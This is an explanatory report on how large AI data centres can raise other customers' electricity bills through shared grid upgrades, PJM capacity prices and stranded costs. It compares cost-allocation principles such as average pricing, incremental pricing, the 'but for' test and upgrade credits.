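# Making data-centre operators pay for grid upgrades, and getting the upgrades built

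## Why can a new data centre raise other customers' electricity bills?

A data centre is a building full of computer servers and the networking and cooling equipment they need. Companies have run data centres for decades, but the ones now being built for artificial intelligence (AI) use far more electricity than older ones. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (McHale and Wiseman, 2026) says that a single "hyperscale" site uses more electricity than 80,000 households. It cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and will use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Meeting this demand requires new power plants, lines and substations, and governments want data-centre operators to pay for them.

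The electricity industry calls a single customer with very high demand a large load, but the threshold varies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power in the United States, used 50 megawatts (MW) at a single site in orders of June 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Utilities set their own thresholds. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale) reports that in one database of utilities' price schedules for large loads and cryptocurrency miners, the median threshold in September 2025 was 25 MW and the highest was 500 MW.

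A new data centre can raise other customers' bills even though it pays for its own electricity, because nearly all US customers pay a share of the average cost of a common system. If the data centre adds more to the cost of that system than it pays in, the other customers cover the difference. This is called a cost shift.

### From the power plant to the customer

Electricity leaves a power plant on high-voltage transmission lines, passes through substations that lower the voltage, and reaches homes over local distribution wires. A big data centre usually connects straight to the transmission system through its own substation. It therefore adds demand to the power plants and the transmission grid, which it shares with other customers.

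| Part of the system | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who regulates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Mainly utilities in most states; independent companies too | The owner, on the instructions of a grid operator where there is one | State commissions (a utility's decision to build); FERC (wholesale sales) |
| Transmission | Mostly private utilities | A regional grid operator for two-thirds of US customers; the utility elsewhere | FERC (prices, access, planning); in many states, the state commission (approval of new lines) |
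| Distribution | The local utility | The local utility | State commission |
| Retail sale | The local utility; in 13 states and Washington, D.C., competing suppliers too | The seller | State commission |

Most customers buy from an investor-owned utility, a private company with a state-granted monopoly over delivery in its territory. In exchange, the state commission sets the utility's retail prices and reviews what it builds, and the utility must serve every paying customer in the area. That duty dates from a time when new customers needed modest amounts of power, but a single customer can now request as much as a small city uses.

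The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the states regulate retail sales, power plants and local distribution. Except in Texas, Alaska and Hawaii, nearly all transmission counts as interstate, because even a line within one state eventually connects to lines outside it.

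A data centre falls on both sides of this division because it buys its power at retail, which states regulate, and its size can force changes to the interstate grid. FERC's June 2026 orders claimed exclusive authority over transmission service on behalf of large loads, including the studies that determine which grid upgrades they need, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). But four months later, FERC told PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Chicago and south to North Carolina, that its plan to cut supply to large loads without matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

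Household bills depend most on how costs pass from the federal level to the state level. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a critical study of data-centre pricing from Harvard Law School, Martin and Peskoe (2025) explain that a state commission must let a utility recover the transmission and wholesale costs that FERC regulates. The commission can only decide which of the utility's customers pay, often using a formula that predates the data centres.

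### How an investment becomes a yearly charge

A utility does not bill its customers for a substation in the year that it builds one. Its investors and lenders put up the money, and customers repay it over the decades that the equipment lasts, with a return on whatever they have not yet repaid. In a proceeding called a rate case, the state commission works out how much the utility needs to collect in a typical year, its revenue requirement:

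revenue requirement = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (permitted rate of return × investment not yet depreciated)

Depreciation is the part of the original cost that customers repay each year. In an invented example, an upgrade that costs $400 million and lasts 40 years has depreciation of $10 million a year. At a permitted return of 7%, customers owe another $28 million in the first year, and taxes, insurance and maintenance might add $10 million. The total is $48 million, or 12% of the investment, though real percentages differ from one utility to the next. The return shrinks as customers repay the investment, so after 20 years it applies to $200 million and comes to $14 million. A flat 12% is therefore a simplification, but it is close enough to show how a one-off cost becomes a yearly charge.

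The commission then divides the revenue requirement among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial, and sets prices that should bring in each class's share. The guiding principle is that each class should pay the costs it causes, but there is much room to argue over how to apply it, and every class hires experts to argue that the others should pay more.

Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, so each new customer reduces the share that others pay. This system also gives utilities a reason to build, since they earn their profit on the capital they invest. Economists call the temptation to overbuild the Averch-Johnson effect, although Wiseman and McHale note that many studies have questioned how strong it is. Utilities aren't guaranteed the return that regulators permit, but customers carry much of the risk. According to Martin and Peskoe, regulators often let a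 utility raise its prices when a project runs over budget.

### Connection facilities and network upgrades

A new data centre needs two kinds of infrastructure. Connection facilities, such as a dedicated substation and the short line that feeds it, join the site to the grid and serve only that site. Network upgrades are additions to the shared grid. Power spreads over every available path, so a large new demand at one point can overload a line or a transformer many miles away. The utility has to reinforce that equipment before the data centre can draw its full supply, and everyone then uses the stronger grid.

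Charging a data centre for connection facilities is fairly simple, because no other customer needs them. Charging for network upgrades is harder. Martin and Peskoe describe a contract between the utility AES and a new data centre, which FERC approved in December 2024. The data centre pays at once for the equipment that connects it. AES adds the cost of the network upgrades to the transmission prices that all its customers pay, and relies on a separate state tariff (the approved document that sets a utility's prices and terms) to collect the money from the data centre over time. If the data centre never opens, or uses too little power to cover the cost, the contract requires it to pay for the upgrades anyway. Ohio's consumer advocate called the wording of this protection "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC held that the complaint was premature and that the advocate could raise it in a later case.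 Martin and Peskoe understand that this arrangement is fairly common, for other heavy users as well as data centres.

### Shared upgrades

A hypothetical example shows how much cost can shift from one group of customers to another. Suppose a transmission grid costs $500 million a year and serves 9,500 MW of peak demand, or $52.63 a year for each kilowatt. A new 500 MW data-centre campus pays for its own connection facilities, but it also needs $400 million of network upgrades, which add $48 million a year at an annual rate of 12%. The grid now costs $548 million a year and serves 10,000 MW. If everyone pays the new average, the price rises to $54.80 per kilowatt-year.

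| Case | Yearly cost of the grid | Price per kilowatt-year | Campus pays | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campus | $500 million | $52.63 | – | $500 million |
| Campus arrives, no upgrades needed | $500 million | $50.00 | $25 million | $475 million |
| Campus arrives, $400 million of upgrades | $548 million | $54.80 | $27.4 million | $520.6 million |
| Upgrades built, campus never arrives | $548 million | $57.68 | nothing | $548 million |

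In the third case the campus pays $27.4 million a year, the same price per kilowatt as everyone else, but the other customers' total still rises by $20.6 million. The campus takes on $25 million of the old grid's cost that the other customers used to pay, but they now pay 95% of the cost of the upgrades, or $45.6 million.

The other customers benefit overall if the upgrades cost less than about $219 million. Because the result depends on that cost, both sides of the public argument can point to real cases. *Unpacking President Trump's Directive to Big Tech* (Hitchcock, 2026) cites research that the consultancy E3 did for Amazon, which found that large loads can lower household prices when they pay more than the minimum cost of serving them. Whether they do so in practice depends on how much new equipment each one needs and on what regulators charge for it.

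The $20.6 million also overstates the harm if the upgrades benefit the other customers. A stronger grid fails less often and can carry cheaper power from farther away. Martin and Peskoe accept that lines built for data centres may have such benefits, but they doubt that these justify the current division of costs. Which principle would divide the costs fairly is a separate dispute.

In some cases, the need for an upgrade can be traced more clearly to one data centre. In July 2024 Virginia's largest utility asked to build a $23 million transmission project for a large data centre. The state commission's staff found that without the data centre's request the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". The utility planned to recover the money through its FERC-approved transmission tariff, and under the state's existing formula households pay about half of all the costs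 in that tariff.

### Higher capacity prices

Besides wires, the grid needs enough power plants available on the hottest and coldest days of the year. In much of the country, a utility builds the plants and adds their cost to its revenue requirement, so the effect on bills is calculated much as it is for shared upgrades. A few regions, including PJM, use a capacity market instead. Capacity is a commitment by a plant or other resource to be available when demand is highest, and utilities in these regions buy it separately from energy.

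The grid operator forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve. It assigns each utility a share of the total, which the utility can cover with its own plants or by buying capacity in an auction. Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. All the sellers receive the price of the last offer accepted. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

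Under that last rule, a new data centre can add a lot to other customers' bills by raising the capacity price. Suppose that the operator in the example needs 9,500 MW, leaving the reserve aside, and that the highest offer it must accept is $60 per kilowatt-year. The campus raises the need to 10,000 MW, and the operator must accept offers of $70 to meet it. The campus pays the full $70 for each of its own kilowatts, but every other customer now pays $70 too. Across 9,500 MW, the increase costs them $95 million a year, several times the shift from the shared upgrades, and most of it goes to the owners of plants that were already running. Utilities that own their plants avoid part of the increase.

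High prices should attract new plants and then fall, but they can climb steeply in the meantime because plants take years to build and connect. Hitchcock points out that a data centre often takes less time to build than the power infrastructure it needs. PJM's July 2024 auction cost customers $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the previous one, though data centres were not the only cause. A data centre can also reduce the supply available in the auction by contracting for the output of an existing plant.

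### Stranded costs

The last row of the table shows the worst case. The utility has built the upgrades but the campus has not come, so the other customers pay the whole $48 million a year for work they did not need. This is a stranded cost, meaning the part of an investment that a utility has not yet recovered when the demand for it leaves or never arrives. Costs can also be stranded if the campus does open. If it takes only 250 MW of its planned 500 MW, the other customers pay about $34 million a year more than before. If it runs at full size for ten years and then closes, $300 million of the original $400 million still has to be repaid.

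Utilities' forecasts may overstate how much new demand will appear. A developer in a hurry may ask several utilities for service but build in only one place, and each utility can include the project in its forecast. In 2023 Georgia Power raised its forecast of growth through 2030 from about 400 MW to about 6,600 MW. Microsoft, a large buyer of power, objected that the method included projects that had not yet chosen Georgia. Utilities have little reason to forecast cautiously, because investors welcome forecasts of growth.

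It is harder to say how often the demand will fail to appear. In August 2024 FERC rejected higher wholesale prices that Basin Electric, a power cooperative, wanted to charge for cryptocurrency miners and other large loads, because it saw too little evidence that the miners posed a greater risk of stranded costs than other customers of similar size. Wiseman and McHale add that much of the demand that rural utilities have lost in recent decades came from traditional industry moving abroad. Still, FERC was concerned enough about the risk to ask, in its June 2026 orders, for standard contracts that commit customers with large loads to pay for the works done for them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

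A contract with one utility may not protect customers elsewhere. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility proposed long-term commitments for its data centres, neighbouring utilities objected that they would remain exposed to the cost of new lines. PJM divides half the cost of certain new regional lines according to each utility's share of regional demand. If the Ohio data centres open, the Ohio utility's share of the cost grows with its demand. If the lines are built but the data centres do not open, its share does not grow, and customers in other states help to pay for the lines.

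## How much have data centres added to other people's bills?

In PJM, data centres accounted for about a tenth of the wholesale price of electricity in the first half of 2026, through their effect on capacity charges alone. At least up to 2024, however, inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest. These findings cover different costs in different years, so they conflict less than they seem to.

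### Capacity charges in PJM

The most detailed estimate comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets and is funded by market users through a charge in PJM's tariff. It calculates what each capacity auction would have cost without data-centre demand in the forecast and attributes the difference to data centres.

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (July 2026) puts the difference at $6.3 billion for the latest auction and $29.4 billion for the last four combined, or 46% of all their capacity charges. The table shows the four years, each beginning in June. The charges for 2026/27 were calculated by subtraction from the monitor's totals.

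| Year of supply | Data-centre demand in the forecast | Total capacity charges | Attributed to data centres | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 7,927 MW | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2026/27 | 11,993 MW | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 2027/28 | 17,071 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | 21,470 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

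Customers have not yet paid most of this money, because PJM buys capacity ahead of time. By early December 2026, roughly $13 billion of the $29.4 billion had come due.

The amount attributed to data centres has shrunk since 2025/26, even though their forecast demand has nearly tripled. One reason is a cap on the auction price, which PJM has applied to the last three auctions. Once the price reaches the cap, extra demand can't push it higher, and the latest auction cleared at the cap across the whole region, according to PJM (2026). The monitor estimates that the cap took $9.9 billion off the charges for 2027/28, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

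Capacity would also have become more expensive without data centres. Total charges were $2.2 billion in 2024/25, and on the monitor's figures they would have reached $5.4 billion the next year with no data centres, so at least a quarter of that first jump had other causes. This is hard to reconcile with the monitor's June 2025 statement, quoted by the American Public Power Association, that market conditions were "almost entirely the result of large load additions from data centers".

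Most of the attributed cost comes from demand that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 relates to data centres that were not yet built. The auction price applies even though the demand behind it may not appear. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had cut data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

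The $6.3 billion for the latest auction is the difference between two totals, and data centres pay part of the higher one, so other customers will not pay all of it. At the auction price of $325 per megawatt per day, data centres with 21,470 MW of demand would pay roughly $2.5 billion a year, leaving about $3.8 billion for everyone else. If the new data centres fail to open, other customers could pay most of the $6.3 billion. PJM also says the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities have their own plants or long-term contracts and so avoid the auction price.

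The monitor also expresses the effect as a share of the wholesale price, which includes energy and transmission as well as capacity. That price averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and would have been $103.40 without the data centres' effect on capacity charges. The $11.11 difference would add about $10 a month to the bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, if its utility passes on the average in full.

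Some news coverage attributes a much larger increase to data centres. Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributes the whole rise in PJM's wholesale price between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 to them. The 76% figure is for wholesale costs, which are only part of a household's bill. The effect that the monitor measured also explains less than a third of the $38 per megawatt-hour price increase over the first half of the year.

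The true effect may be larger than the monitor's figure. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres have also raised energy and transmission costs, which the estimate leaves out. The sensitivity analysis estimates how much cheaper a particular auction would have been with less demand and every other input unchanged. It doesn't account for the possibility that, without the data-centre boom, power-plant owners in PJM might have closed some plants or built fewer new ones.

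### Connection works charged to everyone

It should be easy to charge data centres for the facilities that connect them to the grid, but utilities in PJM often classify these as ordinary transmission equipment and add their cost to all their customers' bills, according to Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers*.

The study is by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that relies on donations. Its energy analyst Mike Jacobs searched utilities' filings on local transmission projects for those that serve data centres directly. The group's *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the total at $4.3 billion for projects approved in 2024 in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. In the group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*,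 Jacobs writes that many of the connections cost $25 million to $100 million each, and that they often include transformers on the data centre's own property.

The $9.3 billion in capacity charges for 2025/26 is a bill for one year, while the $4.3 billion that the group presents as an additional cost is for construction, which customers repay over decades. At the 12% annual rate used in the earlier example, the construction cost comes to about $516 million a year. Spread over all the electricity that PJM's customers used in 2025, that is 64 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with $11.11 for the capacity effect. Customers in areas with data centres pay more than this average because each utility's customers pay for its own local projects. The cost also grows each year as more projects are approved.

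This method has a clear advantage over the monitor's because it doesn't require modelling a market without data centres. Each project on Jacobs's list exists to serve a particular data centre. However, E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* notes that transmission owners report only limited information about their planned projects, so his count may be too high or too low.

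The $4.3 billion is the cost that utilities put into shared prices, before subtracting what the data centres pay back. Data centres pay transmission charges like everyone else, and some owe more under state tariffs, as in the AES contract in Ohio. The net cost to other customers is therefore smaller, but the total doesn't show by how much.

### Forecasts for Virginia and PJM

The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the research body of Virginia's legislature, found in a December 2024 study that data centres were then paying the full cost of their service, but that growing demand would probably raise other customers' costs.

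Virginia's electricity demand was flat from 2006 to 2020, but the forecast behind that warning shows it doubling within ten years if nothing holds it back, mainly because of data centres. JLARC commissioned the forecast from outside consultants, who also modelled the power plants and lines the state would need to meet all or half of that demand. A typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 a month more by 2040, the local news site Annandale Today reports.

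These amounts depend on construction that may not happen. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), building enough to meet the full demand would be very difficult and would require, among other things, adding solar plants at twice the 2024 rate. The increase also covers Dominion's new plants and lines in general, so it includes some costs that data centres don't cause, although they drive most of the growth.

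A more alarming forecast comes from NRDC, an environmental group that campaigns for changes to PJM's rules. Its *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns* projects $163 billion in PJM capacity costs through 2033, or $70 a month for the average household. The forecast is already out of date because it assumed that auction prices would hit a higher cap from the summer of 2028, and PJM has since extended the lower cap to that year.

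### States where demand grew and prices fell

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) examines why prices changed more in some states than in others. The researchers work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US Department of Energy funds. Between 2019 and 2024, average retail prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most, and generally rose in states where demand shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. A regression, which separates the influence of one factor from that of others, confirmed the pattern. Growing demand probably lowered prices by spreading fixed costs over more electricity sales, as in the earlier example of a campus that needed no upgrades.

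The finding concerns demand of every kind, but it may hold for data centres too. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of slides from March by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, notes that significant data-centre demand "does not appear to alter conclusions". A later update extended the data, and Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the key findings as largely unchanged.

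However, a comparison of states can't establish how data centres affected anyone's bill. Cheap electricity attracts industry, so low prices may partly cause the growth in demand. The researchers themselves advise caution with the simple comparison, because several connected factors affected prices at the same time.

The average price can also be misleading. If a state sells 90 terawatt-hours a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and adds 10 terawatt-hours of data-centre demand at 8 cents, the average falls to 14.3 cents, but no existing customer pays less. A lower state average is therefore weak evidence about household bills unless the analyst also looks at household prices.

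### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from timing. The Berkeley Lab comparison, which shows growth lowering prices, ends in 2024, before the increase that Monitoring Analytics measures. PJM's higher capacity charges began in June 2025. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the state of New Jersey, reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26.

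Berkeley Lab and Brattle note that additional supply was relatively inexpensive in the years they studied, and they cite PJM as a sign that the past "may not be a prelude". The evidence suggests that growth in demand tends to lower bills while a region has spare power plants and lines, and to raise them once these run short, though no single study tests this directly.

Spare capacity also depends on when customers use power, because a grid built for the hottest afternoon has room at most other hours. *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends*, a Brattle presentation, argues that utilities can serve new demand at below-average cost by using the existing system more fully throughout the year, which can reduce everyone's prices. Brattle was preparing the full analysis for GridLab and the Utilize Coalition. The argument is sound within its limits, but it is about what could happen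 if utilities manage new demand well, whereas the PJM figures record actual results.

The studies also define cost differently. JLARC found that data centres pay their full cost of service, meaning the share of average cost that the state's formula assigns to them. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts the additional cost of serving each new site. A data centre can pay its assigned share without covering the additional cost of serving it. The campus in the earlier example paid the same price per kilowatt as everyone else, but its upgrades cost more each year than it paid.

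The estimates shouldn't be added together, and none should be treated as the national answer. The monitor's estimate covers only capacity in PJM, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' covers only local connections there. JLARC's is a projection to 2040 for one state. The Berkeley Lab prices include every kind of cost, but they don't separate the effect of data centres from that of everything else that changed.

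### Other causes of rising bills

Energy (the electricity itself, not capacity or wires) has contributed more than capacity to the recent rise in PJM's wholesale price. The January edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) splits the increase between 2024 and 2025 as follows.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $32.59 | $49.28 | $16.69 |
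| Capacity | $3.61 | $13.09 | $9.48 |
| Transmission | $17.73 | $18.53 | $0.80 |
| Total, including smaller items | $55.52 | $82.67 | $27.15 |

Data centres probably account for some of the increase in energy costs, since higher demand brings more expensive power plants into use. Berkeley Lab and Brattle name natural gas as a cause of year-to-year swings in wholesale and retail prices, including the rise in 2025. Over a longer period, they attribute most of the national growth in utilities' costs to transmission and distribution. Large data centres mostly bypass the distribution wires, so they are unlikely to have caused much of the growth in distribution costs.

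Supply has also failed to keep up in PJM, and data centres share the responsibility for that with PJM itself. The New Jersey investigation finds that investors are reluctant to build new plants because they can't tell how much data-centre demand will grow and because PJM keeps considering major changes to its capacity market.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blame PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on power plants and data centres to industry clients. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

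That $12 billion may overlap with the amount the monitor attributes to data centres. In the earlier example, a 500 MW campus raised the capacity price from $60 to $70 per kilowatt-year. Suppose another 500 MW of the region's stated need was a modelling error by the grid operator. Removing either the campus or the error would bring the price back to $60, so an analyst could attribute the whole increase to either one.

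## By what principle should the cost of an upgrade be divided?

US regulators start from the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. Courts treat customers who benefit from an upgrade as having partly caused it, so other customers may have to share the cost even when a utility builds the upgrade because a data centre has asked for power. FERC presumes that everyone benefits from a stronger grid, so most customers pay one average price for transmission. Regulators now have to decide when a data centre should pay something different.

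### Causing a cost and benefiting from it

The Federal Power Act requires prices to be "just and reasonable". *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 1* (Kershaw, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts have read cost causation into that phrase. The case for cost causation rests on fairness and efficiency. A household that has asked for nothing new should not have to pay for someone else's expansion, and a developer who must pay for upgrades has a reason to build where the grid has room.

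A related principle, beneficiary pays, charges each customer a share of the cost "roughly commensurate" with its benefit. Suppose the upgrade in the earlier example, which costs $48 million a year, also saves the other customers $15 million a year through fewer failures and cheaper power. If the 500 MW campus pays the whole $48 million, the other customers get that saving for free. If they contribute $15 million, they are no worse off than without the upgrade, and the campus pays $33 million.

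In 2009 a federal appeals court linked the two principles. It reasoned that a utility that benefits from a new line has partly caused the line's cost, because the line might have been built later, or not at all, without that utility's expected contribution. FERC doesn't have to calculate the benefit exactly, but it needs a plausible reason to think the benefit roughly matches the charge. In that case, FERC wanted midwestern utilities to help pay for high-voltage lines elsewhere in PJM, and the court found that it had not given such a reason. The utilities would gain a little from belonging to the network, but the court doubted that this justified the cost.

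The state consumer advocates of Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey use the same case against charging households for data centres' upgrades. They argue in the Joint Consumer Advocates' *Supplemental Comments* (2026) that these upgrades don't depend on households' money. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the grid works their data centres need. The advocates compare such an upgrade to an interstate highway that taxpayers fund nationwide but whose only exit leads into one business's car park.

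The comparison works best for equipment that the data centre uses fully. It is weaker for a line in the middle of the grid, because other customers can use the line whenever the data centre draws less than its maximum, and after the data centre closes. In practice, FERC has tended to favour dividing costs according to who benefits. One federal court described it as examining "the distribution of benefits, not the original impetus for the project".

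### One average price

Average pricing is the method from the earlier example, in which the campus accounts for 5% of demand and the other customers pay the rest:

other customers' total = 95% × ($500 million + yearly cost of the upgrade)

An upgrade costing $48 million a year raised the other customers' total by $20.6 million. If it costs only $20 million a year, they pay $494 million, $6 million less than before the campus came. They break even at a construction cost of $219 million, or about $26.3 million a year, which is also what 500 MW would cost at the old price of $52.63 per kilowatt. The other customers therefore gain if the upgrade costs less per kilowatt of new demand than the existing grid does, and lose if it costs more.

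EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, applies the same test to the whole system, including power plants, by comparing the long-run cost of serving new demand with the system's average cost. The test can be harder to pass on an old grid, because customers have already paid off much of its cost and new equipment may be expensive by comparison.

Below the break-even point, average pricing benefits everyone, and nobody has to trace a particular line to a particular customer. It also treats old and new customers alike, since the grid had to expand for existing customers too when they arrived, and most of them did not pay separately for it.

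However, it gives a developer almost no reason to choose a site where the upgrade would cost less. The campus pays $26 million a year if its upgrade costs $20 million, and only $27.4 million a year if the upgrade costs $48 million. The other customers bear nearly all of the difference, although they had no say in where the campus was built.

### The higher of two prices

FERC also lets a utility charge a customer the cost of the upgrades that customer needs, known as incremental pricing, if that is higher than the average price. The utility cannot charge the customer both.

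This policy grew out of a dispute over the terms Pennsylvania Electric filed in 1991 for carrying a 60 MW plant's output across its grid to a neighbouring utility. Pennsylvania Electric wanted to charge the average price plus the savings it would lose because the plant's power would take up lines that could otherwise bring in cheaper electricity. FERC refused because the company would be charging twice for the same capacity. In 1994 FERC extended this ruling into a general ban on such "and" pricing. It wanted to protect utilities' existing customers, but also to stop utilities from overcharging outsiders who needed their lines.

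The table applies each method to the campus, with figures in millions of dollars for the first year. The last row shows the result if the campus paid for both its upgrade and its share of the existing grid.

| Pricing method | $20 million upgrade: campus pays | $20 million upgrade: others pay | $48 million upgrade: campus pays | $48 million upgrade: others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 26 | 494 | 27.4 | 520.6 |
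| Own upgrade only | 20 | 500 | 48 | 500 |
| Higher of the two | 26 | 494 | 48 | 500 |
| Own upgrade plus share of existing grid | 45 | 475 | 73 | 475 |

Under the higher-of method, other customers share the gain from a cheap upgrade and don't pay for an expensive one, which seems a good compromise. But the method is optional, and utilities seldom choose the incremental price, according to Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2*. They consider a rule that would require utilities to charge large loads the higher price.

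The result also changes over time. A customer that pays only for its own upgrade contributes nothing to running or replacing the rest of the grid, although it relies on that grid too. Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026), which the utility company Exelon commissioned, models a 200 MW customer over 30 years. For about the first 15 years, the customer pays more in total if it pays for its own upgrades. After that, its total is higher under the average price. Concentric describes the later gap as a cost shift to other customers.

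The Harvard Electricity Law Initiative (2026) objects that Concentric doesn't apply the same label to the first 15 years, when a customer on the average price would have paid less than its upgrades cost. Many data centres' contracts with utilities last between 8 and 20 years. If a data centre on the average price leaves after ten, other customers lose money because it never reaches the later years, when it would have paid more than its upgrades cost. The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify incremental pricing for a data centre that stays. Meyer and colleagues suggest switching such a customer to the average price once that exceeds the incremental price.

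FERC also recognized this problem in 2025, when it rejected a Duke Energy agreement with a large customer, partly because the customer would have paid only for network upgrades during its first five years.

### Why the "but for" test is hard to apply

The usual test for which upgrades to charge to a data centre is whether the utility would have needed them "but for" the new customer. Engineers model the flow of power without the customer and list the upgrades the grid would need, then add the customer and run the model again. The customer is responsible for any upgrades needed only in the second run.

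FERC already uses this test for new power plants. Meyer and colleagues report that it has contributed to delays of several years, because the answer depends on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute and because engineers may have to repeat their studies whenever a nearby project drops out. Developers often can't estimate the charge before choosing a site, which undermines the argument that it will steer them towards places where upgrades are cheap.

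Upgrades also come in large units. Suppose the grid near the campus has 400 MW to spare, and the smallest practical upgrade costs $400 million and adds 1,500 MW. The 500 MW campus exceeds the limit by only 100 MW, but the test assigns it the full $400 million. A 400 MW campus would have paid nothing, and so would a second 500 MW campus that arrived a year later and used the leftover capacity.

One remedy is to price the customer's demand in parts. The campus would pay the average price for the 400 MW that the existing grid can carry, and the higher of the two prices for the last 100 MW. FERC approved such an arrangement for a wind farm in 2014, and the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative suggests trying it for large loads. Splitting the price this way would not settle how much of the spare 1,400 MW the campus should pay for.

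Customers who arrive together create a different problem. If the grid has room for either of two campuses but not both, removing either one would make the upgrade unnecessary, so the test makes each responsible for the entire cost. If engineers study them in order of application, the second pays for the whole upgrade and the first pays nothing, even if they applied only a day apart.

Planners can avoid this by comparing the cost of a regional plan that includes all the large loads with the cost of one that includes none. The difference is the cost of the group. This keeps households from paying for the conflict between the two campuses, but planners still need another rule, such as a price per megawatt, to divide the cost within the group.

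The test is also hard to apply to a line that was already due for replacement. Suppose the utility would have spent $250 million on a like-for-like replacement in five years, but the campus needs a $400 million line now. The campus has caused the extra $150 million of spending and brought forward the other $250 million. At an interest rate of 7%, spending that $250 million five years early costs about $72 million, so the campus would owe about $222 million under a simple version of the test. If the old line had 15 years left, its share would be about $309 million. The utility's judgement about the condition of an old line can therefore shift tens of millions of dollars between the campus and everyone else.

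None of this makes the test useless. A line that no forecast included before the data centre applied is easy to assign.

### Credits for upgrades that a customer has funded

A customer can pay for an upgrade upfront and get its money back through credits on its transmission bills. FERC requires this for new power plants outside the regions that grid operators run. If the credits haven't returned the full amount after 20 years, the utility normally repays the rest. California's grid operator requires full repayment within five years.

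In the example, the campus would pay $400 million before the utility built anything. Once it opened, it would owe $25 million to $27 million a year for transmission, and the utility would cancel that bill with credits until they totalled $400 million. Leaving interest aside, this would take about 15 years. The campus would then pay the average price for as long as it stayed.

The Transmission Access Policy Study Group (TAPS) proposed credits for large loads that would return the full payment only if the customer used the grid enough to cover the cost. If the campus never opened, it would get nothing back. If it closed after ten years, it would have received roughly $250 million and lost the other $150 million. Credits are also consistent with FERC's ban on charging twice, and they compensate the campus for paying for something that other customers will use.

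The Joint Consumer Advocates oppose credits because a data centre that received them would not end up paying the full cost of its upgrades, as the pledge promised it would. When the Energy Department proposed that large loads pay for 100% of the upgrades assigned to them, it also asked whether credits should offset the cost. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) then took the same position as the advocates.

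The arithmetic supports the critics on this point. Each credit turns part of the upgrade into the utility's own investment, which the utility then recovers from all its customers. Once the campus has its $400 million back, the other customers are in much the same position as under average pricing. Credits therefore protect them well if a data centre never arrives, but do little to shield them from the cost of expensive upgrades if it does. That isn't a problem when an upgrade costs less than the break-even point, because average pricing would have benefited the other customers anyway.

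Smaller credits are a compromise. In January 2026 California's state commission limited Microsoft's yearly refunds from the utility PG&E to 75% of PG&E's net revenue from the company. The commission was concerned that the standard refunds could repay Microsoft before PG&E had earned enough from the company to cover the cost. In the example, credits worth 75% of the bill would stretch the repayment to about 20 years, and the campus would contribute something to the shared grid throughout.

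NRG Energy, a power company that is redeveloping power-plant sites for data centres, supported the Energy Department's 100% principle in a November 2025 filing. But it asked only that data centres fund upgrades "at least initially", not that they bear the whole cost permanently, and cited the policy for power plants, under which customers get credits.

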